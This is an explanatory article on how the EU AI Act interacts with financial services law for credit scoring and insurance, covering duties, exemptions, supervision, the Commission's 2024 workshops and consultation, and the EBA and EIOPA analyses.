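# The European Commission's workshops on the AI Act and financial services law

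## How the AI Act applies to banks and insurers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers nearly every industry, including finance, where banks, insurers and investment firms already follow extensive EU rules specific to their sector. In June 2024 DG FISMA, the European Commission's department for financial services, opened a written consultation and announced three workshops on AI in finance. According to Eurofi's *AI Act* (2024), a briefing from a think tank on European financial regulation, the Commission wanted to learn from the consultation how financial firms use AI, what risks follow, and how the Act would interact with existing law.

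### One model, two bodies of law

Take a bank that builds software to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. EU banking law governs the bank. It determines how much capital the bank must hold, how the board must control risk, and what the bank has to find out about a consumer before lending. Those rules bind the bank whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network does the work. The lawmakers who wrote the AI Act knew this: financial law applies to firms "including when they make use of AI systems", in the wording on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 158* page. (The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that hosts a copy of the Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons.)

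Marco Almada, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, traces the AI Act's design to EU product safety law in a chapter of *Digital Finance in the EU* (2025), edited by Moretti, Rinaldi and Schlosser. Under that approach, a company may put an AI system on the EU market only if the system meets certain requirements, which depend mostly on what the system is for. They range from almost none for a spam filter to a long list for a high-risk AI system, the most strictly regulated category that the Act still permits.

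The Act divides the duties for such a system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A bank that trains its own scoring model and uses it on its customers is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties in addition to its duties as a lender under banking law.

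The two sets of rules also protect different interests. Capital rules exist to keep the bank solvent, and a good model for that purpose is one that predicts defaults. The AI Act is meant to protect applicants, and a model can discriminate against them even if it predicts defaults well. Recital 58 states that a credit score can decide whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone contract as well as a loan, and that scoring systems can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination or create new ones.

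### The two high-risk uses

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes two financial uses, both in point 5 of *Annex III*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) or to establish their credit score. Point 5(c) covers systems intended for risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in life and health insurance. A model that rates corporate borrowers therefore falls outside point 5(b), and one that prices car or home insurance falls outside point 5(c).

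Point 5(b) itself excludes systems that banks use to detect financial fraud from its high-risk category. Recital 58 adds an exception for systems provided for by EU law that calculate the capital requirements of banks and insurers. The capital exception has a weaker legal basis. Recitals do not bind on their own, although courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as the introduction to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

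Much then depends on whether a firm uses separate systems for separate purposes. The law firm William Fry reports that, under the Commission's guidelines on the high-risk list, a system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. This seems to mean that a bank using one default model for both capital calculations and lending decisions cannot rely on the capital exception for the lending. William Fry also reports that a system used solely for pricing falls outside point 5(b). Insurers have no such exclusion for life and health cover, because point 5(c) specifically lists pricing.

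Under a more general exemption in Article 6(3), a system on the list can fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or a purely preparatory one. Lenders and insurers will rarely be able to use this exemption because, under the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a listed system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as economic situation or health, which is close to a description of credit scoring and life underwriting. A provider who believes that a listed system is not high-risk must document the reasoning before release and register the system.

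### What providers and deployers must do

These duties apply to both financial uses from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed the date from August 2026 in the amending law, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Most of the obligations fall on the provider. Almada's chapter in Moretti and colleagues applies the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 to a credit scoring system. The data must represent the people the system will score and take account of factors such as their geography and behaviour. The system must log its own operation, allow human oversight, and come with instructions the deployer can use to interpret a score. Its outputs must be good enough to guide credit decisions, and remain so if the population changes or an attacker tries to manipulate a score. The provider must also run a risk management system throughout the product's life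 and write technical documentation that lets an authority check all of this.

Article 16 adds organisation and paperwork. As set out in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the provider must:

- run a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building, testing and maintaining the system (Article 17);
- keep the documentation, and any automatic logs under its control (Articles 18 and 19);
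- put the system through a conformity assessment before release (Article 43), then draw up an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking (Articles 47 and 48);
- register (Article 49).

After release the provider has to monitor how the system performs, under Article 72, and report serious incidents, under Article 73.

In a November 2024 presentation, *EU AI Act*, Ana-Maria Fimin of DG FISMA explained that providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves through internal checks, except for remote biometric identification systems (Fimin, 2024). A bank therefore certifies its own scoring model, and an authority reviews the result only afterwards, if at all.

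Deployers have fewer duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists in full. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system in use and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. If they identify a serious incident, they must report it immediately, to the provider first. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Fimin's slides add a duty to explain such a decision to anyone affected who asks.

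Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. For most high-risk uses, this duty applies only to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. But Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) shows that for the two financial uses, points 5(b) and 5(c), every deployer must carry out the assessment, including ordinary commercial banks and life insurers. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, the groups of people the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they might suffer, the human oversight, and what it will do if those harms occur. Data protection law already requires an impact assessment for some processing of personal data, and since the 2026 amendments a deployer may refer to that assessment or copy in the relevant parts.

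### The special regime for financial institutions

Much of this will look familiar to a bank's risk department, which already documents, validates and monitors its models because financial law requires it. Lawmakers responded with a lighter regime for regulated financial institutions. It depends on the internal governance rules in sectoral law, meaning the existing EU rules for banks, insurers, investment firms and payment firms. The laws that matter most here are these:

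- The Capital Requirements Regulation and Directive (CRR and CRD) set the capital, governance and supervision of banks.
- The Consumer Credit Directive governs loans to consumers. Recital 158 refers to the 2008 version, which a 2023 directive replaces.
- The Mortgage Credit Directive covers consumer loans for residential property.
- Solvency II does for insurers roughly what the CRR and CRD do for banks.
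- The Insurance Distribution Directive governs how insurers and intermediaries sell policies.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules on technology risk across financial firms.

Fimin's slides describe two kinds of relief. A firm may meet certain AI Act duties through processes it already runs instead of setting up separate ones. For two other duties, complying with financial law counts as complying with the AI Act.

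| Duty | Article | Position of a regulated financial institution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management system | 9 | May combine it with existing risk procedures |
| Technical documentation and logs | 18, 19, 26(6) | Keeps them with the records that financial law requires |
| Post-market monitoring | 72 | May build it into existing systems if protection is equivalent |
| Quality management system | 17(4) | Met by following financial governance rules, with three exceptions |
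| Monitoring by the deployer | 26(5) | Met by following financial governance rules |
| Data quality, human oversight, accuracy | 10, 14, 15 | No special relief |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | No special relief |

The waiver for quality management is partial. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen components of a quality management system, from design control and testing to staff accountability. A bank that complies with its own governance rules is treated as meeting ten of them. It must still set up the risk management system, post-market monitoring and procedures for reporting serious incidents that the AI Act prescribes, though Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* shows that Article 72 lets it build the monitoring into its existing systems. The waiver also covers only how the firm organises its work, not the requirements for the product. For instance, data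 management is among the ten components, but the training data for a credit model must still meet the quality criteria of Article 10.

The AI Act is unclear about how much relief it gives financial institutions that deploy AI systems. The first part of Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor their systems, warn the authority, suspend a risky system and report serious incidents. The relief for financial institutions covers "the monitoring obligation" in that passage. A natural reading is that a bank can rely on its usual governance for monitoring but must still warn, suspend and report as the Act requires. A bank might argue that the relief extends to those other duties too.

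Fimin's slides use the numbering of an earlier draft. Articles 17(3), 29(4) and 63(4) in the slides are Articles 17(4), 26(5) and 74(6) in the final Regulation, and recital 37 is now recital 58.

According to Recital 158, lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps and started with banks under the CRD. They then extended the same treatment to insurers, insurance intermediaries and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU law, to ensure consistency and equal treatment in the financial sector.

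### Who enforces the Act

Each member state needs market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems. Under Article 74(6), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national authority that already supervises a financial institution also enforces the Act for its high-risk systems by default. The reason given in recital 158 is again coherence, since one authority can apply both the Act and financial services law and include AI checks in its existing inspections.

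This applies only to systems "in direct connection with the provision of those financial services". Credit scoring plainly meets that condition. Software that a bank uses to screen job applicants is also high-risk, under a different point of Annex III, but its connection to financial services is much weaker, and another authority might well be responsible for it. Article 74(7) also allows a member state to choose a different authority in appropriate circumstances, provided that it ensures coordination.

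The European Central Bank supervises banks in the euro area together with national authorities, but Article 74(6) makes the national authorities alone responsible for supervision under the AI Act. They should report to the ECB without delay anything they find that could matter for its prudential work. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that guides the application of the Act, exclusive power over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. However, systems that financial institutions provide and that fall under Article 74(6) remain with the national supervisor.

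The powers are new to most financial supervisors. They get full access to a provider's documentation and the data behind the model. They can demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and tests and documents have proved insufficient. They can order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines, which Eurofi puts at up to 3% of a company's annual global turnover for breaches concerning high-risk systems. Almada thinks supervisors will need technical skills in AI and legal expertise on fundamental rights, which fall outside their traditional remit.

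### The credit bureau

If the bank buys scores from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's payment histories and rates them, instead of building its own model, the bureau's system is still high-risk. One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* is a credit agency that runs a scoring system and shares the scores with someone else, who decides on the loan.

Fimin's slides give credit bureaus as the typical example of a firm that EU financial services law does not regulate. Such a firm has the full set of duties. If it built the system it runs, it is both provider and deployer, so it must create all thirteen components of the quality management system and carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. It cannot meet the monitoring duty by following financial governance rules, because none apply to it. Article 74(6) does not cover it either, so it need not answer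 to a financial supervisor. As a provider, a software company that sells a scoring model to banks is in much the same position. Neither gets the relief available to their customers, presumably because no financial supervisor inspects their governance.

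## What firms and consumer groups told the Commission

The Commission launched the workshops and the written consultation together on 18 June 2024, the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reported. According to the Commission's news item *Commission seeks input from industry on the use of artificial intelligence*, it wanted the input so it could give the financial sector guidance on applying the AI Act.

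### The workshops of October 2024

DG FISMA and the AI Office planned to host three workshops together with national supervisors and the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. The European Commission's call for participants, *AI in finance workshop series*, was open to "financial companies developing AI tools". The organisers would then select companies to present their projects.

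France's securities regulator, the AMF, helped organise the workshops. Its notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), said the organisers mainly wanted firms with concrete AI projects, whether built in-house or with an outside supplier. Firms had until 26 July to apply for the online sessions, which would run between September and December. *AI in finance* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, noted that the make-up of each session would depend on who applied.

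In the end all three took place in October. The fullest public account of them is a single paragraph in the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee* (2025), the ESAs' joint annual report for 2024. Each workshop had its own subject:

1. risk assessment in insurance;
2. creditworthiness assessment in banking;
3. a mixture of other uses, namely the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, trading, and the detection of greenwashing (misleading claims about how green a product is).

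The first two subjects largely match the two financial uses on the AI Act's high-risk list. The third covers uses that are not on that list as financial uses, so the more pressing question there was probably how to apply sectoral law to AI.

Firms from banking, insurance and securities presented their systems and discussed the regulatory implications with members of the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators (EFIF). The ESAs set up EFIF for the national offices that advise innovative financial firms or let them test products under supervision. EFIF's *Summary of Conclusions* (2025) includes a membership list from the following February, which suggests who may have attended. The list has officials from central banks and financial supervisors in 25 countries, and from the ESAs, the ECB, the Commission and the OECD, but no consumer organisations.

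The organisers do not appear to have published the exact dates, agendas, names of the firms or any minutes. The AI Office's role is also unclear. The call for participants lists it as a host, but the European Supervisory Authorities credit only EFIF and DG FISMA. This matters because DG FISMA was responsible for following up the consultation, while the AI Office was drafting the guidelines on the Act, as Freshfields pointed out. If AI Office staff did not attend, firms' comments on the Act had to reach the drafters some other way.

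### What a private demonstration can show

The format was a reasonable way to find out where the law is hard to apply. A bank's developers know which parts of a scoring system are awkward to classify. They can explain to a supervisor, for example, that one component cleans the data, another predicts default and a third sets the interest rate, and ask which of them the AI Act covers. Firms may also speak more freely in private than in a published submission.

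The workshops were a poor way to find out how much harm these systems do. The organisers chose from firms that had volunteered, and each chosen firm described its own project in front of supervisors, possibly including the firm's own. A firm whose model had treated some applicants unfairly had little reason to apply. No one could estimate from a few selected projects how common a practice is in European banking. There is no record of rejected borrowers or policyholders taking part, though they might have described what the systems do to them. Because the organisers published no findings, outsiders cannot check whether officials drew sensible conclusions from what they heard.

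The ECB ran separate workshops with banks in 2025 on credit scoring and fraud detection and published the results without naming the banks. These banks were also describing their own systems, so some of the same doubts apply, but readers can at least see what the ECB learned and disagree with it.

### No further sessions on record

The series seems to have ended there. The summaries of EFIF's four 2025 meetings, in February, May, September and November, contain no report back from the workshops. Fimin's slides on the AI Act in finance, presented in November 2024, only weeks after the workshops, do not mention them either.

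Several events in 2025 were separate from the AI Act workshops. At the February meeting, a Commission representative announced a DG FISMA workshop for March on large technology companies that offer financial services. EFIF recorded in September that DG FISMA had also held workshops over the summer on its Synthetic Data Hub, which gives firms artificial data that imitate real financial records. Firms can use the data to test AI models, among other things.

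The closest match is a workshop on AI supervision that EFIF held in 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions it only in passing, without giving a date, a list of participants or any role for DG FISMA. A course list from EU SDFA (2024), a training academy for financial supervisors, includes an ESMA workshop called "Supervising AI: market trends and use cases", planned for 18 and 19 March 2025. The two may be the same event. Neither has any documented link to the 2024 series.

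At the February meeting, four months after the workshops, EFIF members considered ESMA's proposal that EFIF help the AI Office design AI regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the Act requires member states to set up. Members saw limited value in sending operational details such as staff numbers. EFIF recorded that these supervisors recommended comparing the duties in the AI Act with those in sectoral law, a task the European Banking Authority (EBA) took up for banking and payments in its mapping exercise.

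### The written consultation

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024) was open to more people than the workshops were. It invited answers from all interested parties, including consumer associations, until 13 September 2024. The questionnaire had 43 numbered questions and further sets for particular industries. Its first part dealt with AI in general, the second with specific uses in banking, insurance, securities markets, market infrastructure and asset management, and the third with the AI Act.

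The Commission said at the outset that it did not aim to create "new duplicative requirements" for AI in finance, or requirements that might stifle innovation. It left competition policy out of scope, although one question was about the danger of many firms relying on a few AI suppliers.

Consumer groups could respond, but the Commission had designed the questionnaire for organisations that develop or use AI, or plan to. The Commission first asked whether respondents use AI systems, and later asked which development tools they use and whether AI has changed their business models. An association of savers has little to say about those last two topics.

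The third part has a similar slant. In Questions 36 to 38, the Commission asks firms which functions should not count as high-risk, and why, taking the exemptions in Article 6(3) one by one. In Question 43, it asks whether any financial rules impede the development of AI, such as a ban on risk models that nobody can fully explain. It never asks which further uses should be high-risk, because lawmakers had already settled the list and the Commission was looking for cases on which firms needed guidance. Even so, the answers would naturally contain more arguments for narrowing the high-risk category than for widening it.

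Other questions gave critics more opportunity to raise concerns. The Commission asked whether AI reduces or increases discrimination in lending, and how insurers can make sure their systems are not biased. It asked whether trading algorithms might learn to collude, or all stop trading at once. It also asked whether automated investment advice can meet the legal requirements if the underlying model sometimes produces false information.

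Respondents scored 17 challenges and risks, including bias, cybersecurity, legal liability and cost, and ranked eight kinds of harm that widespread use of AI might cause, including harm to consumers. These scores and rankings would have been some of the most useful results, because they could show, for instance, whether banks worry more about discriminating or about the cost of compliance, and whether consumer groups rank the dangers differently.

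The Commission had promised a report on the findings, "depending on the progress made", but none seems to have appeared. In May 2026 the Commission's web page for the consultation, also titled *Targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024), still listed only the questionnaire and a privacy statement, both from the day of the launch. Some organisations posted their answers on their own websites. These answers are useful for following the arguments, but they come from organisations that wanted readers to see their position, and they give little indication of how many respondents agreed.

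### Are the existing rules enough?

The Commission wrote in its questionnaire that financial law, although not aimed at AI, already manages many of the risks AI poses. Its example was algorithmic trading, which falls under the EU's rules on investment services (MiFID) and on market abuse. On this view, a new rule for AI would often repeat an existing one, and firms would have to prove the same thing twice.

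Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, raised a similar concern about data. When the Commission asked whether public policy should encourage companies to exchange data for training AI, the federation replied that any such initiative should be aligned with the EU's other data-sharing laws, such as the Data Act. This is an argument for consistency and does not by itself show that existing law protects policyholders well enough.

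The insurers also doubted one of the benefits the Commission had suggested, that AI could convert a company's accounts from a national standard to an international one. They said this was not feasible because an AI system lacks the necessary insight into detailed internal data.

BETTER FINANCE (2024), which represents individual investors and other users of financial services, accepted that AI systems must comply with laws such as MiFID and the market abuse rules. But it argued that more clarity was needed about uses of AI beyond the high-risk ones.

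Investors may have particular reason to care about this, because the high-risk list covers people who apply for loans or for life and health insurance, but not people who take investment advice from a chatbot. According to the Commission's questionnaire, the AI Act mainly requires the firm to make clear to these customers that they are dealing with a machine. MiFID governs whether the advice suits the customer, but lawmakers wrote it before chatbots of this kind existed.

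The two positions are partly compatible, because a rule can apply to an AI system without anyone having explained what it requires in that case. For example, MiFID requires investment advice to be suitable, but a firm may not know how much testing it must do before it lets a language model give that advice. In August 2024, firms had little guidance. Freshfields listed initial guidance that ESMA had issued that May on using AI in services to retail investors, and non-binding guidance that EIOPA, the insurance authority, had issued in 2021. None of the European supervisory authorities had yet issued formal guidelines on AI.

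The remaining disagreement is about what to do if the old rules turn out to have gaps. Guidance can explain existing duties but cannot create new ones. In questions 41 and 42, the Commission asked whether firms wanted guidance on what supervisors expect for high-risk and all other uses, and whether that guidance should set out general principles or deal with specific uses. It did not ask whether consumers needed new rights.

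### Is a regression model AI?

A more technical dispute, over whether generalised linear models (GLMs) are AI systems, may have larger consequences. Many credit scores and insurance prices come from GLMs, a family of statistical methods decades older than the current wave of AI. If GLMs are not AI systems, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them, even when a bank uses them to decide who gets a loan.

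Logistic regression, the member of the family most common in credit scoring, works as follows. An analyst chooses a few facts about each applicant, such as income and the number of missed payments. The model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results to get a number *z*. It then converts *z* into a probability of default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

A computer finds the weights by fitting the formula to the records of past borrowers. If the weight for a missed payment is 0.7, each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e<sup>0.7</sup>, or about two. Insurers often use a version in which the factors multiply an expected cost. If the base cost is €200 a year and the factor for smoking is 1.8, the predicted cost for a smoker who is otherwise average is €360 a year.

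The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. There is a good case that logistic regression fits this definition. The computer derives the weight of 0.7 from data, as it does with the weights of a neural network. The output is a prediction, and it influences whether someone gets a loan.

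The case against counting a generalised linear model (GLM) as AI relies on the recital that accompanies the definition (recital 12 in the final Act), which distinguishes AI from simpler, traditional software. In a GLM, people choose the variables and the shape of the formula, and the computer only estimates the weights, which anyone can then read. Banks and their supervisors also have long experience with these models, so the Act's requirements might add paperwork without revealing much new.

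The Commission knew that the boundary was uncertain. Question 39 asked respondents whether it was clear that their systems fell within the Act and, if not, which "algorithmic/mathematical models" caused the doubt. The Actuarial Association of Europe filed its response, *Targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024), on the closing day. Actuaries have a stake in the question because GLMs are among their standard tools for setting insurance prices.

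The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude certain systems based on established methods, such as linear and logistic regression. The Commission reasoned that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Other generalised linear models are closely related and could presumably be excluded too.

In November 2024 the Commission had opened another consultation, on the definition of AI and the Act's prohibitions, and Fimin's slides link to it. It was open to every industry, and many companies outside finance also use regression, so the financial firms should not be credited with this result.

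The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the reasons for regulating credit scoring. Two banks could train models on the same lending records, from a period when loan officers treated some neighbourhoods unfairly, with one using logistic regression and the other a large collection of decision trees. Both models can repeat that unfair treatment, which is the danger described in recital 58, but only the second bank would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. The first bank's model is easier to check, because an auditor who can read a dozen weights is more likely to notice that postcode counts for too much. Data protection and consumer credit law still apply to both banks.

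Banks may not be able to rely fully on the exclusion. The passage in the guidelines is about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, which does not describe credit scoring well. The guidelines also call for each system to be assessed individually, and they do not bind the courts. A bank that treats its regression models as exempt therefore takes some legal risk, especially if it feeds them variables produced by a more complex model.

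## How supervisors compared the AI Act with financial law

The EBA compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025, as supervisors in EFIF had recommended. It sent the results to John Berrigan, the head of DG FISMA, and Roberto Viola, the head of DG CNECT, in a letter dated 21 November 2025. It published the letter on 17 December (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). EIOPA, the insurance authority, also wrote about AI and sectoral law that year, but left out high-risk systems.

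### The EBA's mapping exercise

The EBA looked at one high-risk use, evaluating people's creditworthiness and credit scores. In the annex to its letter, it identified the obligations in EU banking and payments law that relate to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including requirements for which the Act gives banks no relief.

The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and financial law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines of its own. But it expected that banks would have to put some effort into integrating the two.

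The finding of "no significant contradictions" is modest, because two laws contradict each other only if a bank cannot obey one without breaking the other, for instance if one made it delete records that the other made it keep. Two laws that both require a report on the same model do not contradict each other, however much the second report costs. The finding is therefore compatible with what firms had told the Commission about duplication. In June 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described applying the AI Act on top of the strict existing rules for banks' models as a key challenge.

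The EBA wrote some of the rules it compared with the AI Act, including its guidelines on lending. This is a reason for some caution about its view that the rules need no additions for now.

### A model for consumer loans

Suppose a bank builds a model from many decision trees and uses it to score applicants for consumer loans. The exclusion for regression does not cover this model, and the bank is both its provider and its deployer. Several sets of banking rules already apply to the model.

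The most detailed of the financial rules that supervisors compared with the AI Act are in the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), but they cover only banks that have their supervisor's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring apply more widely and include a passage on automated models for judging creditworthiness. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives credit applicants certain rights.

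| AI Act requirement | Banking rules on the same subject | Can the bank rely on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | CRD on risk control; DORA on technology risk | It may combine the procedures |
| Data governance (10) | CRR on model data; EBA lending guidelines | No |
| Technical documentation (11, 18) | CRR on documenting rating systems; EBA lending guidelines | Only for where it keeps the documents |
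| Logs (12, 19) | CRR on keeping data; DORA on logging | Only for where it keeps the logs |
| Transparency (13) | EBA lending guidelines on understanding models | No |
| Human oversight (14) | CRR on human judgement; EBA guidelines on overrides | No |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (15) | CRR on validation; DORA on security | No |
| Quality management (17) | CRD and EBA guidelines on internal governance | Yes, with three exceptions |

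If the entry in the last column is "no", the bank can still reuse a test it has already run, but it must show that the test meets the AI Act's own requirement.

**Risk management.** The bank already has a process for identifying and controlling risks, mostly risks to itself. Under Article 9 it must also consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If lending to someone who defaults costs the bank €6,000, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it €500 in lost interest, an ordinary credit risk process will concentrate on the first mistake. The second matters more to the applicant, who might be left without a car to get to work. The bank must consider this harm too, but can do so within its existing process.

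Under the CRR, the data behind a capital model must represent the bank's actual borrowers. Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance, requires data suited to the people the system will be used on, which for credit scoring means everyone who applies. Applicants include people the bank rejects, and it has no repayment history for them. If it turned down most self-employed applicants ten years ago, its records contain few self-employed borrowers, and those few were probably unusually safe. A dataset can therefore meet the CRR requirement and still be a poor basis for scoring new applicants. Statisticians can estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, but their methods rely on assumptions that the bank cannot fully check.

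Article 10 also requires the bank to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The EBA's lending guidelines already call for policies to detect and prevent bias. But the bank may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health to find out whether the model treats some groups worse, and the Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using such sensitive data to assess creditworthiness. The AI Act permits using it to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission from providers of high-risk systems to deployers, and to other AI systems. The bank would have to keep the data used for testing strictly apart from the data used for scoring.

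A bank with an approved capital model already has a detailed file on the model's design, assumptions and validation. The AI Act lets the bank keep the new technical documentation with that file, but the documentation must still cover everything listed in Annex IV of the Act. This includes the model's accuracy for specific groups of people, which a validation report on the whole loan portfolio may well lack. The bank must keep the documentation for ten years after it puts the system into service.

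The position on logs is similar. The CRR requires banks with approved models to store the data they used to assign loans to risk grades, and DORA's technical standards require logging of events in IT systems. But a rejected application never becomes a loan, so the bank's loan records may not cover it. The AI Act requires the system to log its operation for rejected applicants too.

**Transparency.** Article 13 covers what a provider must tell a deployer. In this example, the bank's model developers must write instructions for its own lending department, explaining what the score means, how accurate it is and when it is unreliable. Under the EBA's guidelines, a bank should already understand its models' methods, data, assumptions and limits, so the developers should have most of this information.

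Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, but only where EU law does not already provide that right. The directive should therefore cover most explanations for consumer loans, and one good explanation will probably satisfy both laws.

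**Human oversight.** The same directive lets the consumer ask for a person to review the assessment and the decision after the decision is made. Article 14 requires the bank to design the system so that people can oversee it whenever it is in use. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. The CRR and the EBA's guidelines also call for human judgement and ways to override a model, so a bank may already have the procedures. It still has to make sure that loan officers can use them in practice. An officer who has two minutes per application and must justify every decision to overrule the score is unlikely to do so often.

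**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** Banks regularly check a model's predictions against what borrowers later did, and DORA already requires them to protect and test their systems. The AI Act also requires protection against attacks specific to machine learning. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the training data so that the model learns false patterns. An applicant, or a broker acting for many applicants, might also discover which small changes to a form raise the score, and make those changes even though the applicant is no more able to repay. An ordinary security test might not cover this.

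The bank can rely on its ordinary governance for most of the quality management requirement. Under banking law and DORA, the board has final responsibility for risk, including technology risk, and separate control and audit functions check the people who take the risks. The AI Act requires a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, which a bank should already have. The 2026 amendments also softened the Act's training duty, so that providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring that staff are sufficiently AI-literate.

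Incident reporting is one of the three exceptions. Under the AI Act, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 limits its AI Act reports to incidents of this kind. Even if DORA counts as equivalent, a bank would still have to report these breaches under the AI Act. They are the incidents its DORA team is least likely to notice, because the team watches for failures and intrusions, and a model can unlawfully discriminate for years without either.

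Some AI Act duties, including the EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking and registration, have no close counterpart in banking law. A supervisor's permission for a bank to use a model for capital purposes does not replace the conformity assessment.

The same permission complicates the capital exception. Under Article 144 of the CRR, a bank that wants to use its own ratings to calculate capital must also give them an essential role in approving credit. Lawmakers wanted to stop banks from showing supervisors one model and lending on the basis of another. A bank will therefore find it hard to keep a capital model out of lending decisions, and so out of the high-risk category. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on how the high-risk list interacts with Article 144.

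### The limits of comparing legal texts

A comparison like the EBA's is a sensible first step. Banks can use it to see which parts of their existing files they can reuse, and lawmakers can see where the AI Act overlaps with banking law but offers no relief. It also takes few resources, because lawyers can do it before any bank has applied the new rules.

The method cannot measure what compliance costs. That would require following several banks as they adapt a model and recording the extra staff time, testing and outside advice. Costs can also come from causes unrelated to overlap between the AI Act and financial law. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden of complying with the AI Act was "heavier than expected". They attributed this to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies and the frameworks for assessing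 conformity.

A bank without permission to use its own capital models may also need to do more to comply with the AI Act than the table suggests. The CRR's detailed rules on model data, validation and documentation do not apply to it, so it must rely on the EBA's shorter guidelines and its own voluntary practices. The AI Act may be the first law to require such a bank to provide this much evidence about a scoring model.

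A comparison of texts also cannot show whether lenders treat applicants fairly. Among applicants who would repay their loans, a bank's model could reject 50 out of 1,000 in one group and 150 out of 1,000 in another. The bank could still have a policy on bias, a complete file and a trained loan officer, and so have something to show under every heading in both laws. Someone would have to test the model's results to find the difference, which is difficult because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The EBA's mapping exercise was not designed to test results, but supervisors could ask banks for such tests or commission them.

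### EIOPA's opinion on AI in insurance

EIOPA published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) on 6 August, a few months before the EBA finished its letter. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and covers insurers and intermediaries such as brokers. It deals with AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk, such as those for pricing car insurance, handling claims and detecting fraud. The AI Act adds little for these systems beyond some transparency duties and AI literacy requirements for staff, so most of the rules for them come from sectoral law.

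Much of that law predates the widespread use of AI in insurance. EIOPA explained how supervisors should interpret it:

| Subject | Existing insurance rule | What EIOPA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Insurance Distribution Directive: act honestly, fairly and in customers' best interests | Reasonable efforts to remove bias; monitoring of results; a way to complain |
| Data | Solvency II: complete, accurate and appropriate data | The same standard for training and test data, including data bought from others |
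| Records | Solvency II rules: orderly records | Enough records to reproduce and trace the model's results |
| Explanation | Insurance Distribution Directive: comprehensible product information | Full explanations for supervisors, simple ones for customers who ask |
| Human oversight | Solvency II: effective internal controls | Defined roles, escalation procedures and training |
| Accuracy and security | Solvency II and DORA | Performance measures, fall-back plans and protection against attacks |

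An insurer first assesses how much harm an AI system could do, then chooses measures in proportion. EIOPA listed factors such as the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data, how far the system acts on its own, and whether the insurance is compulsory. A model that prices compulsory car insurance would therefore need more scrutiny than one that sorts internal mail.

Proportionality also lets an insurer compensate for a weakness in an AI system. For example, nobody can fully explain how a neural network estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. EIOPA accepts that an insurer with no suitable alternative may make up for this with better data governance or closer human oversight.

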